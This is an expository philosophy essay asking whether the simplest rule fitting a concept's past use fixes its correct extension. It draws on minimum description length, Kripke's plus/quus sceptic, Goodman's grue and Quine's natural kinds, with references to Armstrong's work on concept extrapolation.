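# Is the simplest extension of a concept the correct one?

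## What is the claim that the simplest extension is the correct one?

The extension of a concept is the set of all things to which the concept correctly applies, including things that nobody has judged yet. The extension of "chair", for example, includes chairs that carpenters will build next century. People learning a concept, or arguing about one, have only its past use to go on, which is the finite record of cases to which people have applied the concept or refused to apply it. Many different extensions fit any such record, and the problem of choosing among them comes up in the philosophy of language, in statistics and in machine learning from labeled examples.

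The claim is that, of all the rules that agree with a concept's past use, the shortest one determines what the concept correctly applies to. This sounds close to common sense, since nobody thinks that "chair" means "chair until the year 2100 and teapot afterwards", a longer rule that also fits past use. Applying the claim requires a definition of length, and its defenders can mean quite different things by "correct".

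### Two rules for one word

Suppose workers in a warehouse call some objects "daxes" and say that others are not daxes. An observer notes four features of each object: whether it is red or blue, a cube or an egg, smooth or furred, and dark or glowing.

| Object | Red? | Cube? | Smooth? | Dark? | Dax? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
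| 3 | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 5 | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | no | no | yes | no | no |
| 7 | no | no | no | yes | no |
| 8 | no | no | no | no | no |
| 9 | yes | no | no | yes | ? |

"A dax is anything red" fits all eight labels. So does "a dax is any smooth cube". The two rules part ways over object 9, a red, dark, furred egg, which is a dax if the red rule is right and not a dax if the smooth-cube rule is. (Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists an object of this sort in his slides *“Generalised” models*.)

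Philosophers call this underdetermination. Four yes/no features make sixteen kinds of object. An extension for "dax" is a choice of yes or no for each kind, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible extensions. The workers' eight labels cover eight of the kinds, which leaves 2⁸ = 256 extensions. For any kind the workers have not judged, half of these include it and half don't. Sorting more objects of the eight familiar kinds would not rule out any of the 256.

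### Measuring the length of a rule

The description length of a rule is the number of bits needed to state it in a given language. Let the observer's language have eight symbols: the four features, "not", "and", "or", and "everything". Eight symbols take three bits apiece, since 2³ = 8. If "and" and "or" stand in front of the two things they join, the language needs no brackets. The red rule is then a single symbol and costs 3 bits. The smooth-cube rule is "and smooth cube", three symbols, 9 bits. No other rule that fits the labels is as short as the red one, so the simplicity proposal makes object 9 a dax. (A language with one symbol for smooth cubes and only a long phrase for red would reverse the ranking, a difficulty for later sections.)

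A language of eight symbols can state very few rules. The most general choice is a full programming language, and this leads to Kolmogorov complexity: the length of the shortest program that prints a given string and then halts. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares a string of 10,000 digits that repeats 0001 over and over with a record of 10,000 coin tosses. A one-line loop prints the repeating string. For the coin tosses there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the record itself. In symbols, if U is the computer that runs the programs and |p| is the length of program p in bits, then

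K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }.

The same idea applies to rules. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) define K(f) as the length of the shortest program that computes the function f. Let x₁ to xₙ be the objects people have judged and y₁ to yₙ their verdicts. Under the simplicity proposal, f* is the function with the smallest K(f) among those for which f(xᵢ) = yᵢ in every case, and the extension is the set of all x for which f*(x) is "yes". Nobody can carry this out in general because, as Grünwald notes, no program can find the shortest program for every possible set of data. In practice, people therefore measure length in a less expressive language, as with the daxes.

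The formula also demands a perfect fit, which is a lot to ask of a record that people have made. A two-part code relaxes the demand. It describes the data by first stating a rule H and then whatever the rule leaves unexplained, and the best rule is the one that minimizes the sum

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the length of the rule and L(D|H) the length of the data D once the rule is known. Shaw and colleagues picture a sender and a receiver who can both see the objects, while only the sender knows the labels. In their notation the sender's cost for labels Y on objects X is −log₂ α(h) − log₂ p(Y|X; h), where α(h) is the prior probability of the hypothesis h and p the probability that h gives to the actual labels. A rule of 3 bits corresponds to a prior probability of 2⁻³. Minimizing the cost therefore amounts to choosing the most probable hypothesis after seeing the data, provided that one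 accepts the prior.

We can score the daxes by hand if each rule is followed by a list of its exceptions. One bit indicates whether another exception is coming, and three more bits identify it among the eight objects. The red rule has no exceptions and takes 3 + 1 = 4 bits, while the smooth-cube rule takes 9 + 1 = 10. "Cube" is as short as "red", but it gets objects 3 and 4 wrong, so its total is 3 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 12. Sending the eight labels would take 8 bits, so on a table this small only the red rule is shorter than the list of labels. With a hundred objects of the familiar kinds, the labels would take 100 bits, and the red and smooth-cube rules would still take 4 and 10. The difference between the two rules stays at six bits, which corresponds to a prior probability ratio of 2⁶, or 64 to 1, in favor of red.

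Suppose the workers now refuse to call object 9 a dax. Picking one object out of nine takes four bits, so the red rule with one exception takes 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 bits, still less than 10. The red rule is therefore still the shortest, and the new label is treated as an exception to it (whether such a label is a mistake is discussed in a separate section). If the workers then refuse to call a second red egg a dax, one that glows, the red rule with two exceptions takes 14 bits and is no longer the shortest.

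Statisticians have long chosen classification rules in roughly this way. *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Quinlan and Rivest, 1989) uses description length to build decision trees, which classify a case through a series of questions about its features.

But in a language as rich as a programming language, a "rule" that permits exactly the observed data and nothing else always reaches the minimum total, as *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) points out. The first part of the description then contains everything and the second part is empty, so the rule is no help with object 9. The paper's remedy is to look for a description whose total is close to the minimum and whose first part is simple. If A is a set that contains the data x, and |A| is the number of its members, the aim is to make K(A) as small as possible while keeping K(A) + log |A| within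 a constant of K(x). So it matters whether "the simplest account of past use" means the description with the shortest total or the shortest rule whose total is close to that minimum.

### Three readings of the claim

On the constitutive reading, being simplest is what makes an extension correct. Once the shortest rule is fixed, the workers' intentions and the nature of the objects have no further bearing on how object 9 should be labelled. This is a claim about what correctness consists in, so it fails if there is one clear case where the simplest rule gives one answer and people who have mastered the concept, with all the facts before them, rightly give the other. Ties are also a difficulty for this reading. After the workers have turned away both red eggs, "smooth cube", "red cube" and "red and smooth" are all 10 bits long, but they disagree about a smooth blue cube, so either that cube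 has no correct label or something other than length determines it.

The evidential reading makes a weaker claim. Simplicity is a sign that an extension is correct, but something else, such as what the workers meant, makes it correct. A few counterexamples would not refute this reading, because good evidence sometimes misleads. It would count against the reading if simplicity were a poor guide to what people meant in cases where we can find out independently, such as by asking them. If the shortest rule turned out to be the intended one no more often than its longer rivals, the odds of 64 to 1 for red would be an artifact of the observer's notation. The constitutive reading implies that simplicity is evidence of correctness, but simplicity could be evidence without being what makes an extension correct.

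On the predictive reading, the claim is that a learner that favors simple rules will arrive at the intended extension. Grünwald's defense of short descriptions is somewhat similar. He calls the preference for simple models a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false, and he denies that it rests on a belief that simple models are more likely to be true. In his example, a learner uses polynomials to approximate the exponential function, which no polynomial matches exactly. The learner picks polynomials by description length, starting with simple ones and moving to higher degrees as data come in. With high probability, it gets as close to the curve as one likes, although none of its hypotheses is true.

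Learners that prefer simple rules but don't reach the correct extension would be evidence against the predictive reading. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer Armstrong co-wrote, describes a classifier that has to separate pictures of wolves on snow from pictures of foxes on grass. It may learn to tell white from green, which is the simplest difference between the two sets, and fail when the animals change habitat. This is an illustration rather than an experimental result. A learner could also fail because it can't find the shortest rule. Shaw and colleagues built a simple solution to an algorithmic task by hand and showed that their measure of description length favored it, but standard training methods that started from random settings did not find it. The evidential reading could therefore be true in a domain even if the predictive reading fails there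 for every learner now in use.

### When the world or the picture of it changes

The choice between "red" and "smooth cube" makes no difference as long as the warehouse receives only the eight familiar kinds of object, but it matters when a red egg arrives. It can also start to matter when people learn more about the objects they already have. The egg in Armstrong's slides has vanadium inside it. If the workers start to check which of two metals each object contains, there are 32 kinds of object instead of 16. The eight labels settle only eight of them, and the number of extensions that fit the labels rises from 256 to 2²⁴, or more than 16 million.

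Armstrong calls this problem model splintering, which happens when the features or concepts on which people built their goals break down as the model of the world changes. Concept extrapolation means extending the old concept to situations where it no longer works as it stands. Franklin and colleagues illustrate both with death. Before the twentieth century, they write, death was defined as the heart stopping, which was clear, easy to measure, and accompanied by permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and have the patient up and about the next day. An automated police officer using the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. The usual definition changed to brain death, and Franklin and colleagues expect it to change again if medicine ever learns to rebuild brains.

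The general diagnosis is that most everyday concepts stand for bundles of features that happen to occur together, and as long as they do, past use cannot show which of them mattered. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong puts the cases on a continuum. At one end is a car in a new color, which is plainly still a car. At the other are changes of ontology, the basic categories in which people describe the world, where it may be quite unclear how to extend the concept. Some old concepts have a single successor, but others have several. For example, he counts both the physicist's definition of temperature and the neuroscience of feeling hot or cold as direct descendants of the everyday notion. If he is right about that, there is not always a single correct extension that the shortest rule could match.

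Simplicity has a limited place in Armstrong's account. His essay *Reward splintering for AI design* considers a machine that has learned from examples which situations people value. It gives each candidate rule r the weight exp(−d(r,R) − c(r)), where d measures how far r departs from the human labels R and c measures how complex r is. The sum d + c is the two-part code again, misfit plus length. Armstrong uses the weights to detect when rules that fit the labels well would lead to very different choices, rather than just to pick the top candidate. When they would, he wants the machine to ask people for more labels or to act conservatively, in a way that is tolerable under all the serious candidates.

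Armstrong would add unlabeled examples to the labeled cases, because they show which features can occur separately. An unsorted red egg would show the observer that something can be red without being a cube, but not which of those features the workers care about. For that he turns to meta-preferences, people's preferences about how their concepts and values should develop. The essay lists consistency, respect for the individual, conservatism, simplicity and analogy with other values, so simplicity is one of several things people want from an extension. The AXRP interviewer raised an artificial case, asking why we shouldn't suppose that someone wants a high bank balance only until the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length, and a low one after that. Armstrong granted that the rule's extra complexity counts against it, but said "I don't want to rely too much on complexity".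 He gave more weight to the fact that no other human value flips like this and that people would reject the flip if asked.

A formal argument about preferences lies behind his reluctance. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who knows everything a person would do and wants to work out the person's goals. The person's behavior depends on both their goals and how they pursue them, well or badly. They argue that, in any reasonable programming language, a description that pairs the true goals with the true way of pursuing them is about as long as one that reverses both, and that both yield the same behavior. The observer therefore can't tell them apart by watching more or by preferring shorter programs. They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about goals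 or rationality that observation can't supply. Their theorem is about goals, and how far it applies to the extensions of words is an open question. Armstrong told AXRP that choosing among candidate extensions may not be the harder part, since one of the bigger challenges is to have the right one among the candidates at all.

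## Does simplicity answer Kripke's sceptic about rules?

The choice between "red" and "smooth cube" assumed that the warehouse workers meant something definite by "dax", and that the observer only had to find out what. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke presented an argument that there is never anything to find out. He drew it from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work and gave it to an imaginary sceptic, without fully endorsing it. The sceptic concludes that no fact about a speaker determines whether she means one thing or another by a word. If he is right, simplicity can't help anyone find the rule she meant, because there is no such rule.

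### Plus and quus

Kripke's main example is ordinary addition. A speaker has added many numbers, but none as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she works it out and answers "125". The sceptic tells her that, given what she meant by "+" in the past, she should have answered "5". Perhaps she has always meant quaddition, or "quus" for short, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* defines as follows:

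x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise.

Every answer she has given so far fits quus as well as plus. The sceptic admits that his suggestion is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, something about her must make it false, and he asks what that is.

An answer to the sceptic must identify the fact that constitutes her meaning plus rather than quus, and show how she is justified in answering "125". Kripke adds that the directions for each new case must somehow be "contained" in the fact. He puts no restriction on what kind of fact it may be.

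Kripke's sceptic doesn't question a speaker's memory or arithmetic. Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, explains the strategy by imagining that she can recall everything she has ever done, said, thought and felt. Suppose she still can't justify the claim that she meant plus. If a fact about her meaning would have to lie somewhere in that record, then there was no such fact. The same argument applies to what she means now, because today's thoughts and actions will be part of the record tomorrow and will help no more than the earlier ones did.

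Kripke then goes through the candidates. Instructions she once gave herself consist of words, so the sceptic can ask what she meant by those. Her dispositions, meaning the answers she would give if asked, look more promising. Even before the question came up, she was disposed to answer "125" to 68 + 57, which seems to rule out quus. Kripke responds by redefining quus, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022). The new function agrees with addition for all pairs of numbers small enough for her to have any disposition to add them, and gives, say, 5 for the rest. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so no answer she would give can distinguish the new quus from plus.

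Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything by any word "insane and intolerable". On his reading, Wittgenstein gives up the search for a fact about what a speaker means and instead describes when members of her community may say that she means plus, which is roughly when her answers agree with theirs in enough cases. Those who appeal to simplicity are more ambitious, because they try to show the sceptic which function the speaker meant.

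### The extra clause

As programs, the two functions look like this:

```
plus(x, y):   x + y
quus(x, y):   if x < 57 and y < 57 then x + y, else 5
```

Quus takes longer to define than plus because it needs a test and a second outcome. We can measure the difference in a language with eight symbols, "x", "y", "5", "57", "+", "<", "and" and "if", at three bits each, where each operator comes before the things it joins, as with the daxes. Plus is "+ x y", which takes 9 bits. Quus is "if and < x 57 < y 57 + x y 5", which has twelve symbols and takes 36 bits, even though 57 has its own symbol. If length fixes prior probability, the 27 extra bits give odds of 2²⁷ to one, or about 134 million to one, in favor of plus.

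The sceptic can defeat a simple appeal to dispositions by replacing the 57 in the definition of quus with a number too long for anyone to read. The program for quus would still need the extra clause, so it would still be longer than the program for plus. A language with a short name for quus and none for plus could reverse this ranking.

### Kripke's reply

Kripke considers and rejects this kind of answer on pages 37 to 39 of his book. In a passage quoted in Green's *Explaining away Kripke's Wittgenstein* (2021), he writes that considerations of simplicity can help people decide between hypotheses, but "they obviously can never tell us what the competing hypotheses are". The sceptic claims that nothing could make "she meant plus" true. Until someone says what would make it true, calling that hypothesis more probable than "she meant quus" is empty.

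Kripke compares the sceptic's problem to the study of electrons. According to *The paradox and the solution* (2020), a lecture handout on the book, his point is that people can't observe electrons directly, so they choose the hypothesis that explains their observations most simply. A higher being that could observe electrons would not need to rely on simplicity. Nor would it need to prefer plus as the simpler hypothesis if it could look into the speaker's mind and history. It would see which function she meant, if there were anything to see, but the sceptic claims that it would find nothing.

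This is a good objection to the evidential reading, which needs something other than simplicity to make an extension correct, and the sceptic is asking what that is. Odds of 134 million to one in favor of plus don't help a defender who can't say what would make plus correct.

Green thinks that the defender can say it, at least if explaining people by what they believe and mean is a branch of empirical psychology. Scientists posit mitochondria and solar flares because theories that include them explain the data, and they don't first have to show that such things meet a philosopher's conditions. "She means plus" and "she means quus" would then be two explanations of the same behavior, and we would understand both well enough to compare them. Quus fits the data equally well, by design, so Green lets simplicity decide. (By a simpler theory he means one with fewer posits or fewer unsupported assumptions,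 which is not quite the same as one with fewer bits.)

Green's argument restores something for simplicity to be evidence of, but it relies on a view of psychology that limits what simplicity can show. On this view, as he describes it, there is no correct or incorrect behavior beyond what a person is likely to do, as far as explaining behavior goes. That may be enough to predict her next answer, but it gives little support to a claim about the correct extension of a concept, which is supposed to hold even where people are likely to get it wrong. Green doesn't insist on this view. He argues that if explaining people also involves holding them to standards, interpreters may legitimately take some meanings for granted when they work out others, and the sceptic has no right to forbid it. His answer then no longer depends on simplicity.

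### Simplicity as the missing fact

On the constitutive reading, the speaker's meaning plus by "+" consists in plus being the shortest function that fits her use of the sign. Kripke's complaint that nobody has said what the hypotheses are doesn't apply here, because this definition specifies what would make each one true.

The higher being is no problem for it either. To find out what she meant, the being would look up her past answers and compare the lengths of the functions that fit them. It would need the lengths however much it knew, because they would be part of the fact. The defender has to reject an assumption that Wright makes explicit, that facts about meaning must lie in her behavior or her mental history if they lie anywhere, because the length of a program lies in neither. But plenty of facts about a person depend partly on things outside her, such as whether she is the tallest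 in her family, and Kripke said that any kind of fact could be cited. David Lewis's answer also depends on something outside the speaker, namely how natural the candidate meanings are.

The constitutive reading also offers a reply to a sceptic who questions one word after another. In Wright's version, a speaker remembers having thought that by "green" she didn't mean anything that would require an object to change color at some date in order to stay green. The sceptic answers that by "color" she may have meant "schmolor", a concept related to his deviant greens as color is to ordinary green. If the shortest interpretation of her whole vocabulary is the correct one, this move weakens his case, because he has to add a clause for "schmolor" to the one he already added for "green", and each further reinterpretation makes his account longer.

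The whole vocabulary also has to be included because people can mean quus. Suppose a logician decides to use "+" for quus, writes down the definition, and then by chance applies it only to small numbers. Plus would be the shortest rule that fits her sums alone, but 5 is plainly the correct answer to 68 + 57 in her notation. The constitutive reading gets this case right only if her definition counts as part of her use and its words have their ordinary extensions. So the shortest rule for a single word, taken by itself, is not always the correct one.

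Before measuring how simple a rule is, someone also has to decide which past uses are uses of the same word. Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, makes this point about dispositions. A speaker sometimes uses "bank" for a financial institution and sometimes for the side of a river, so which of her uses belong together depends on what she means. The sceptic can likewise ask whether all her uses of "+" belong together. A defender of simplicity could group uses by length too, treating "bank" as two words when two short rules are shorter in total than one long one. That seems reasonable for "bank", but the simplest account of past use must then cover how uses are grouped into words as well as the rule for each word, which makes it much larger than a single rule fitted to a list of labels.

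### Is she justified in answering "125"?

Even if simplicity supplies a fact that singles out plus, that fact must still meet Kripke's second condition. He held that the relation between meaning and future action is "normative, not descriptive". Plus could be the shortest function that fits a speaker's past answers without that fact obliging or entitling her to answer "125".

How serious this is depends on what the condition requires, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several interpretations. The weakest requires only that a meaning sort uses into correct and incorrect ones, which the shortest rule does for every pair of numbers. On a stronger interpretation, a speaker's meaning plus creates a categorical obligation for her to answer "125", whatever she wants. The length of a program doesn't seem to create such an obligation, but many philosophers deny that meaning creates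 one either. They hold that she ought to say "125" if she wants to tell the truth, which is compatible with the simplicity proposal.

Simplicity faces a more serious problem if the speaker's meaning has to guide her, so that she isn't guessing and could justify her answer by citing what she meant. A program does contain directions for every case, but she hasn't read it. She also didn't compare plus with its rivals before she answered, and if length means Kolmogorov complexity, no general method could have found the shortest program for her. She may happen to follow the same rule as the program, but then her grasp of the rule guides her, and the sceptic wanted to know what that grasp consists in.

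One could reply that what makes an answer correct needn't be what leads a person to give it. For example, a calculator's designer and its user may both rely on its answers without knowing why they are true. I think this reply is fair as far as correctness goes, but it meets only part of Kripke's demand, because he wanted a single fact that both makes the answer correct and leads the person to give it.

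### Did she follow an algorithm?

A more familiar answer appeals to a fact about the speaker herself. She meant plus because she followed a procedure for adding. In Kripke's example, she counts out x marbles, counts out y marbles, pushes the heaps together and counts the result. This answer better explains how her meaning guides her, since she could have the procedure in mind as she works. But the sceptic asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way, unless it was formed from two heaps, one of them with 57 or more items, in which case the answer is 5.

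Writing the procedure for a machine doesn't answer the sceptic. Sprevak (2008), in *Kripke’s paradox and the Church–Turing thesis*, applies the sceptic's doubt to the basic operations of a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time. "Scan" might mean "squan", which is to scan a symbol unless it is "57", and in that case to return "5". The 9-bit program for plus has the same weakness, because "+ x y" is a program for addition only on a machine that adds when it reads "+".

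Sprevak gives algorithms a limited role in answering the sceptic. If some other theory fixed the meanings of a few basic terms, and if a computer could in principle apply the words of natural language correctly, then algorithms could extend the solution to the rest of the language. Simplicity might fix those basic meanings, since it would favor counting and scanning over "quount" and "squan", which both need an extra clause. It would have to settle only the basic terms, but it would have to do so without relying on an algorithm.

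### Which dispositions count?

Jared Warren defended dispositions in 2020 with a reply to the redefined quus. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein’s Monster*, explains how it works. Few people can answer 1,091 + 2,906 at once, but most would reach 3,997 by adding the columns one at a time. With numbers long enough, a speaker would die before she reached the last column. She is still disposed to add the digits in each column correctly, and linking those steps gives the right sum. Warren calls this a composite disposition, and it means that her dispositions don't run out at any size of number. (A sceptic could ask why the steps should be linked in the usual way beyond the trillionth column. Simplicity could help Warren there, since any other way of linking them needs an extra clause.)

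Kripke also objected that people are disposed to make mistakes. Warren therefore counts only answers that a speaker would give in the overwhelming majority of cases, would tend to repeat on rechecking, and would give when nothing interferes with her thinking. He says that these answers always match addition.

Guardo grants him that for the sake of argument and asks why those dispositions fix the meaning. The speaker also has dispositions to answer when drunk or exhausted, and they are just as real. Saying that the sober ones count because they produce the right answers is circular, since they were supposed to explain what makes an answer right. Berg thinks appealing to ideal conditions has a similar defect, because it assumes a standard of correctness that the theory hasn't supplied. Guardo compares this with neuroscience, where researchers who identify stored knowledge with states of the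 neocortex are expected to say what is special about the neocortex. He thinks dispositionalists have nothing comparable.

Simplicity could help identify which rule a speaker follows, without circularity. Berg describes a speaker who adds on repeated attempts at a sum, and asks why she isn't "temporally quadding", which means quadding on every prime-numbered attempt and adding on the others. Her answers conflict with that rule only on the prime-numbered attempts. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, so the share of conflicting answers approaches zero, and Warren's test of rechecking can't exclude the rule. We can exclude it on grounds of simplicity, because it needs a clause about primes that makes it longer. We can also use simplicity to count scattered slips as exceptions, as with the first red egg that the workers turned away.

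The appeal to simplicity has more trouble with mistakes that follow a pattern. A speaker might forget to carry whenever she is drunk, and so answer "15" to 68 + 57. Her drunken procedure for adding columns is shorter than addition because it leaves out a step. If the simplest of her regular habits fixed what she meant, "+" would stand for that procedure. Choosing the habit behind most of a speaker's answers would favor addition for most people, but a speaker who was usually drunk would then mean something different from her sober neighbors.

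Guardo's question also applies to length. Someone who says that the sober dispositions count because they follow the shortest rule has to explain why short rules should determine what is correct. The most plausible explanation is that people learn from few examples and tend to settle on the same simple rules, which lets them understand one another. But then correctness depends on the rule they share, and its shortness is a reason to expect that they share it. This is the evidential reading again, with a fact about the community settling what the sceptic said no fact could settle.

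## Does what counts as simple depend on the language?

The bit counts for the daxes and for quus came from languages with short words for the parts of the obvious rule. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how much can depend on that choice of words. He was writing about induction, drawing conclusions about unobserved things from observed ones, and his best-known example was the color of emeralds.

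### Green and grue

Suppose that every emerald anyone has examined so far has been green. People expect the next one to be green too. Goodman introduced the word "grue", which with 2100 as the critical date has this definition:

x is grue if someone observes x before 2100 and x is green, or nobody observes x before 2100 and x is blue.

"Bleen" is defined the same way with the colors swapped. A stone doesn't have to change color in 2100 to be grue, because the definition uses the date only to sort stones by when someone first observes them.

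Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the same evidence. But an emerald first dug up in 2101 would be green on the first hypothesis and blue on the second. Goodman called a predicate projectible if its observed instances support conclusions about unobserved ones. "Green" seems projectible and "grue" doesn't, and his "new riddle of induction" is the problem of explaining why.

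Whether "grue" has a more complicated definition than "green" depends on which words a speaker starts with. For someone who starts with "green" and "blue", the definition of "grue" contains two colors and a date. But people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green". For them, a thing is green if someone observes it before 2100 and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen.

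We can compare the lengths of the same rules in two languages, each with eight symbols at three bits a symbol. Both languages have "seen" (someone observes the thing before 2100), "if", "not", "and", "or" and "everything". As in the program for quus, "if" takes a test followed by two outcomes. One language adds "green" and "blue", and the other adds "grue" and "bleen". Each row below states one rule in both languages.

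| With words for green and blue | With words for grue and bleen |
|---|---|
| green (3 bits) | if seen grue bleen (12 bits) |
| if seen green blue (12 bits) | grue (3 bits) |
| blue (3 bits) | if seen bleen grue (12 bits) |
| if seen blue green (12 bits) | bleen (3 bits) |

If length determines prior probability, the language on the left gives odds of 2⁹, or 512, to one in favor of green over grue, and the language on the right gives the same odds in favor of grue. Emeralds observed before 2100 can't change these odds, because both rules fit them.

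Rudolf Carnap, one of the first philosophers to reply, distinguished primitive properties such as green from complex ones such as grue. Hatef (2024) points out in *Projectibility and Science* that this means giving up on solving the problem by the form of sentences alone. The distinction needs an account of what makes a property primitive, since "grue" is a primitive word in the right-hand column.

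### Whose language?

"The shortest rule that fits past use" therefore picks out an extension only once someone specifies a language. In *The Simplest Hypothesis*, the Princeton philosopher Gilbert Harman (1988) points out that any hypothesis can be given a one-symbol name. We could expand abbreviations before counting symbols, but he sees no objective way to tell which expressions are abbreviations.

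A defender of the constitutive reading might measure simplicity in the language of the people who use the concept. Suppose two communities, one for each column of the table, have called exactly the same stones "verds", all of them before 2100. Miners then find a green stone in 2101. The stone is a verd under the shortest rule in the first community's language but not under the shortest rule in the second's. That is not absurd, since two communities can mean different things by the same word.

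But "green" also has only a finite past use. If its extension were really that of "grue", the shortest rule for "verd" in the first community would still be "green", and it would exclude the green stone from 2101. So we can use length to extend a concept once a basic vocabulary has its extensions, but not to determine those extensions. This also weakens the suggestion that we could use simplicity to distinguish a Turing machine's "scan" from the deviant "squan", because "squan" needs an extra clause only in a language that already has a word for scanning.

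Dependence on the language weakens the other two readings less. On the evidential reading, the odds of 512 to one count as some evidence if there is independent reason to think that the speakers' concepts are short in the language on the left. The predictive reading depends on whether the learner finds the same things simple as the people who supplied the labels, which experiments can test.

Simplicity sometimes means positing fewer things rather than using fewer symbols, but both hypotheses posit the same emeralds. One could still call the clause about 2100 superfluous, since it explains nothing about the stones observed so far. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* notes that superfluity is a reason to remain agnostic about something, not to deny it. Cutting the clause about unobserved stones leaves only the claim that emeralds observed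 before 2100 are green, which doesn't settle the color of a stone first observed in 2101.

### Dates and eyesight

Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, lists reference to time and place among the things that might be wrong with "grue". But a speaker of a language in which "grue" is a basic word would make the same complaint about "green". A ban on dates would also exclude respectable concepts such as "medieval", and it would allow deviant ones that don't mention a date. Any feature shared by all the observed cases can replace the date. Quus uses the size of the numbers, and a variant of "grue" could use the depth of the mine the emeralds came from.

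A more promising complaint is that nobody could apply "grue" without checking the date. A person who has lost track of the year can see that a newly found stone is green but can't say whether it is grue. Speakers of the other language can't make the same complaint about "green", at least if they have eyes like ours. A green stone found in 2099 and another found in 2101 would look alike to them, so they would need to know the date to call the first one grue and the second one bleen.

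This breaks the symmetry, but the difference comes from human eyes, and creatures whose color vision switched in 2100 would have the opposite difficulty. Harman objects that it doesn't generalize. He doubts that anyone can draw a general line between observational terms and others, and asks whether "emerald" is one. The riddle also arises equally for hypotheses about things nobody can see. Ease of observation is also a poor guide to extending a concept. Brain death is harder to check than a stopped heart, but few people would go back to the old definition of death for that reason.

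Norton (2003), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that what is new in the riddle is the claim that no account of induction could separate the ordinary continuation from the deviant one, since any evidence for either would favor both equally. That claim requires a perfect symmetry between the two vocabularies, and he argues that this requirement defeats it.

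Perfect symmetry is hard to maintain beyond a table of four color words. A spectrometer would give the same reading for green stones found in 2099 and 2101. Someone who says "grue" but keeps the ordinary word for wavelength has to put a date into the law connecting the two, and another into the law connecting color with the chromium in the stone. A whole science therefore takes longer to state in a partly deviant vocabulary than in the ordinary one. Replacing every relevant term, including "wavelength" and "chromium", could restore the symmetry, and length would then again not favor either vocabulary.

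### Goodman's answer

Goodman's own solution relies on the record of past inferences. People have projected "green" from observed to unobserved things many times, and "grue" hardly ever. He called a predicate that has often been projected "entrenched", and held that, other things being equal, people should project the better entrenched of two rival predicates. Harman notes that, on this view, the earliest inferences were blind because no predicate had a history yet, and that people became justified in preferring one predicate to another only after they had been projecting for a while.

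Goodman thought that categories are right because they have become entrenched, not that entrenchment is a sign of some deeper correctness. In his view, why these categories became entrenched doesn't affect the solution. Hatef sees two relativistic consequences in this. It puts the reliability of inductive knowledge in doubt, since a community that had long projected "grue" would be as justified as we are. It also encourages the idea that people construct the world's categories rather than find them.

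Harman worries that Goodman's theory of projection is trivial. If we judge such a theory by how well it accounts for the projections people have made, Goodman's may amount to the claim that people have projected the sort of predicates they have projected.

Goodman counts how often people have projected "green" in the past. To do that, he also has to know that they meant green by the word and not grue, and the record of their past use can't establish this. He could take the meaning of "green" for granted because he was asking about emeralds, but someone asking which extension of a concept is correct can't.

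Entrenchment also doesn't help where a concept has no record. Until surgeons learned to stop and restart a heart, every projection of "dead" fitted both the heart definition and the brain definition, so the word's history was no reason to prefer either. Goodman did allow new predicates to inherit entrenchment from older, related ones, but that doesn't settle the question here, because "heart" and "brain" are both long-used words. The same is true of "red", "smooth" and "cube" when the red egg reaches the warehouse.

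### Innate similarity

W. V. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, started from similarity, which he took to be older than language. He argued that people expect the next emerald to be green because green emeralds are similar to one another. Two grue emeralds are less similar if one was found before 2100 and the other after, since the first is green and the second is blue. For Quine, a projectible predicate is one that is true of all and only the things of a kind, and kinds depend on similarity.

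This gives different results from counting symbols even in ordinary English. "Not black" is only one symbol longer than "black", so the two are almost equally simple when measured by length. Quine held that the complement of a projectible predicate need not be projectible. Ravens form a kind, but the things that aren't ravens include leaves, shoes and prime numbers. He used this point to answer Carl Hempel's puzzle, in which a green leaf seems to confirm that all ravens are black because it is neither black nor a raven.

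Quine calls our sense of similarity one of our "animal endowments" in a passage that Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces. He says that, so far as this sense fits regularities in nature, it is presumably a product of natural selection. Creatures with a better sense of which things go together made better predictions and left more offspring.

But natural selection has acted only on what has already happened. An ancestor whose sense of similarity was due to switch in 2100 would have eaten the same berries and avoided the same snakes as everyone else. Quine's defender can answer that such a switch would need a built-in calendar, which would take resources to grow, and that mutations would soon break a mechanism that did nothing for thousands of generations. That is a good explanation of why people don't have the switch, but it doesn't show that emeralds found in 2101 will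 be green.

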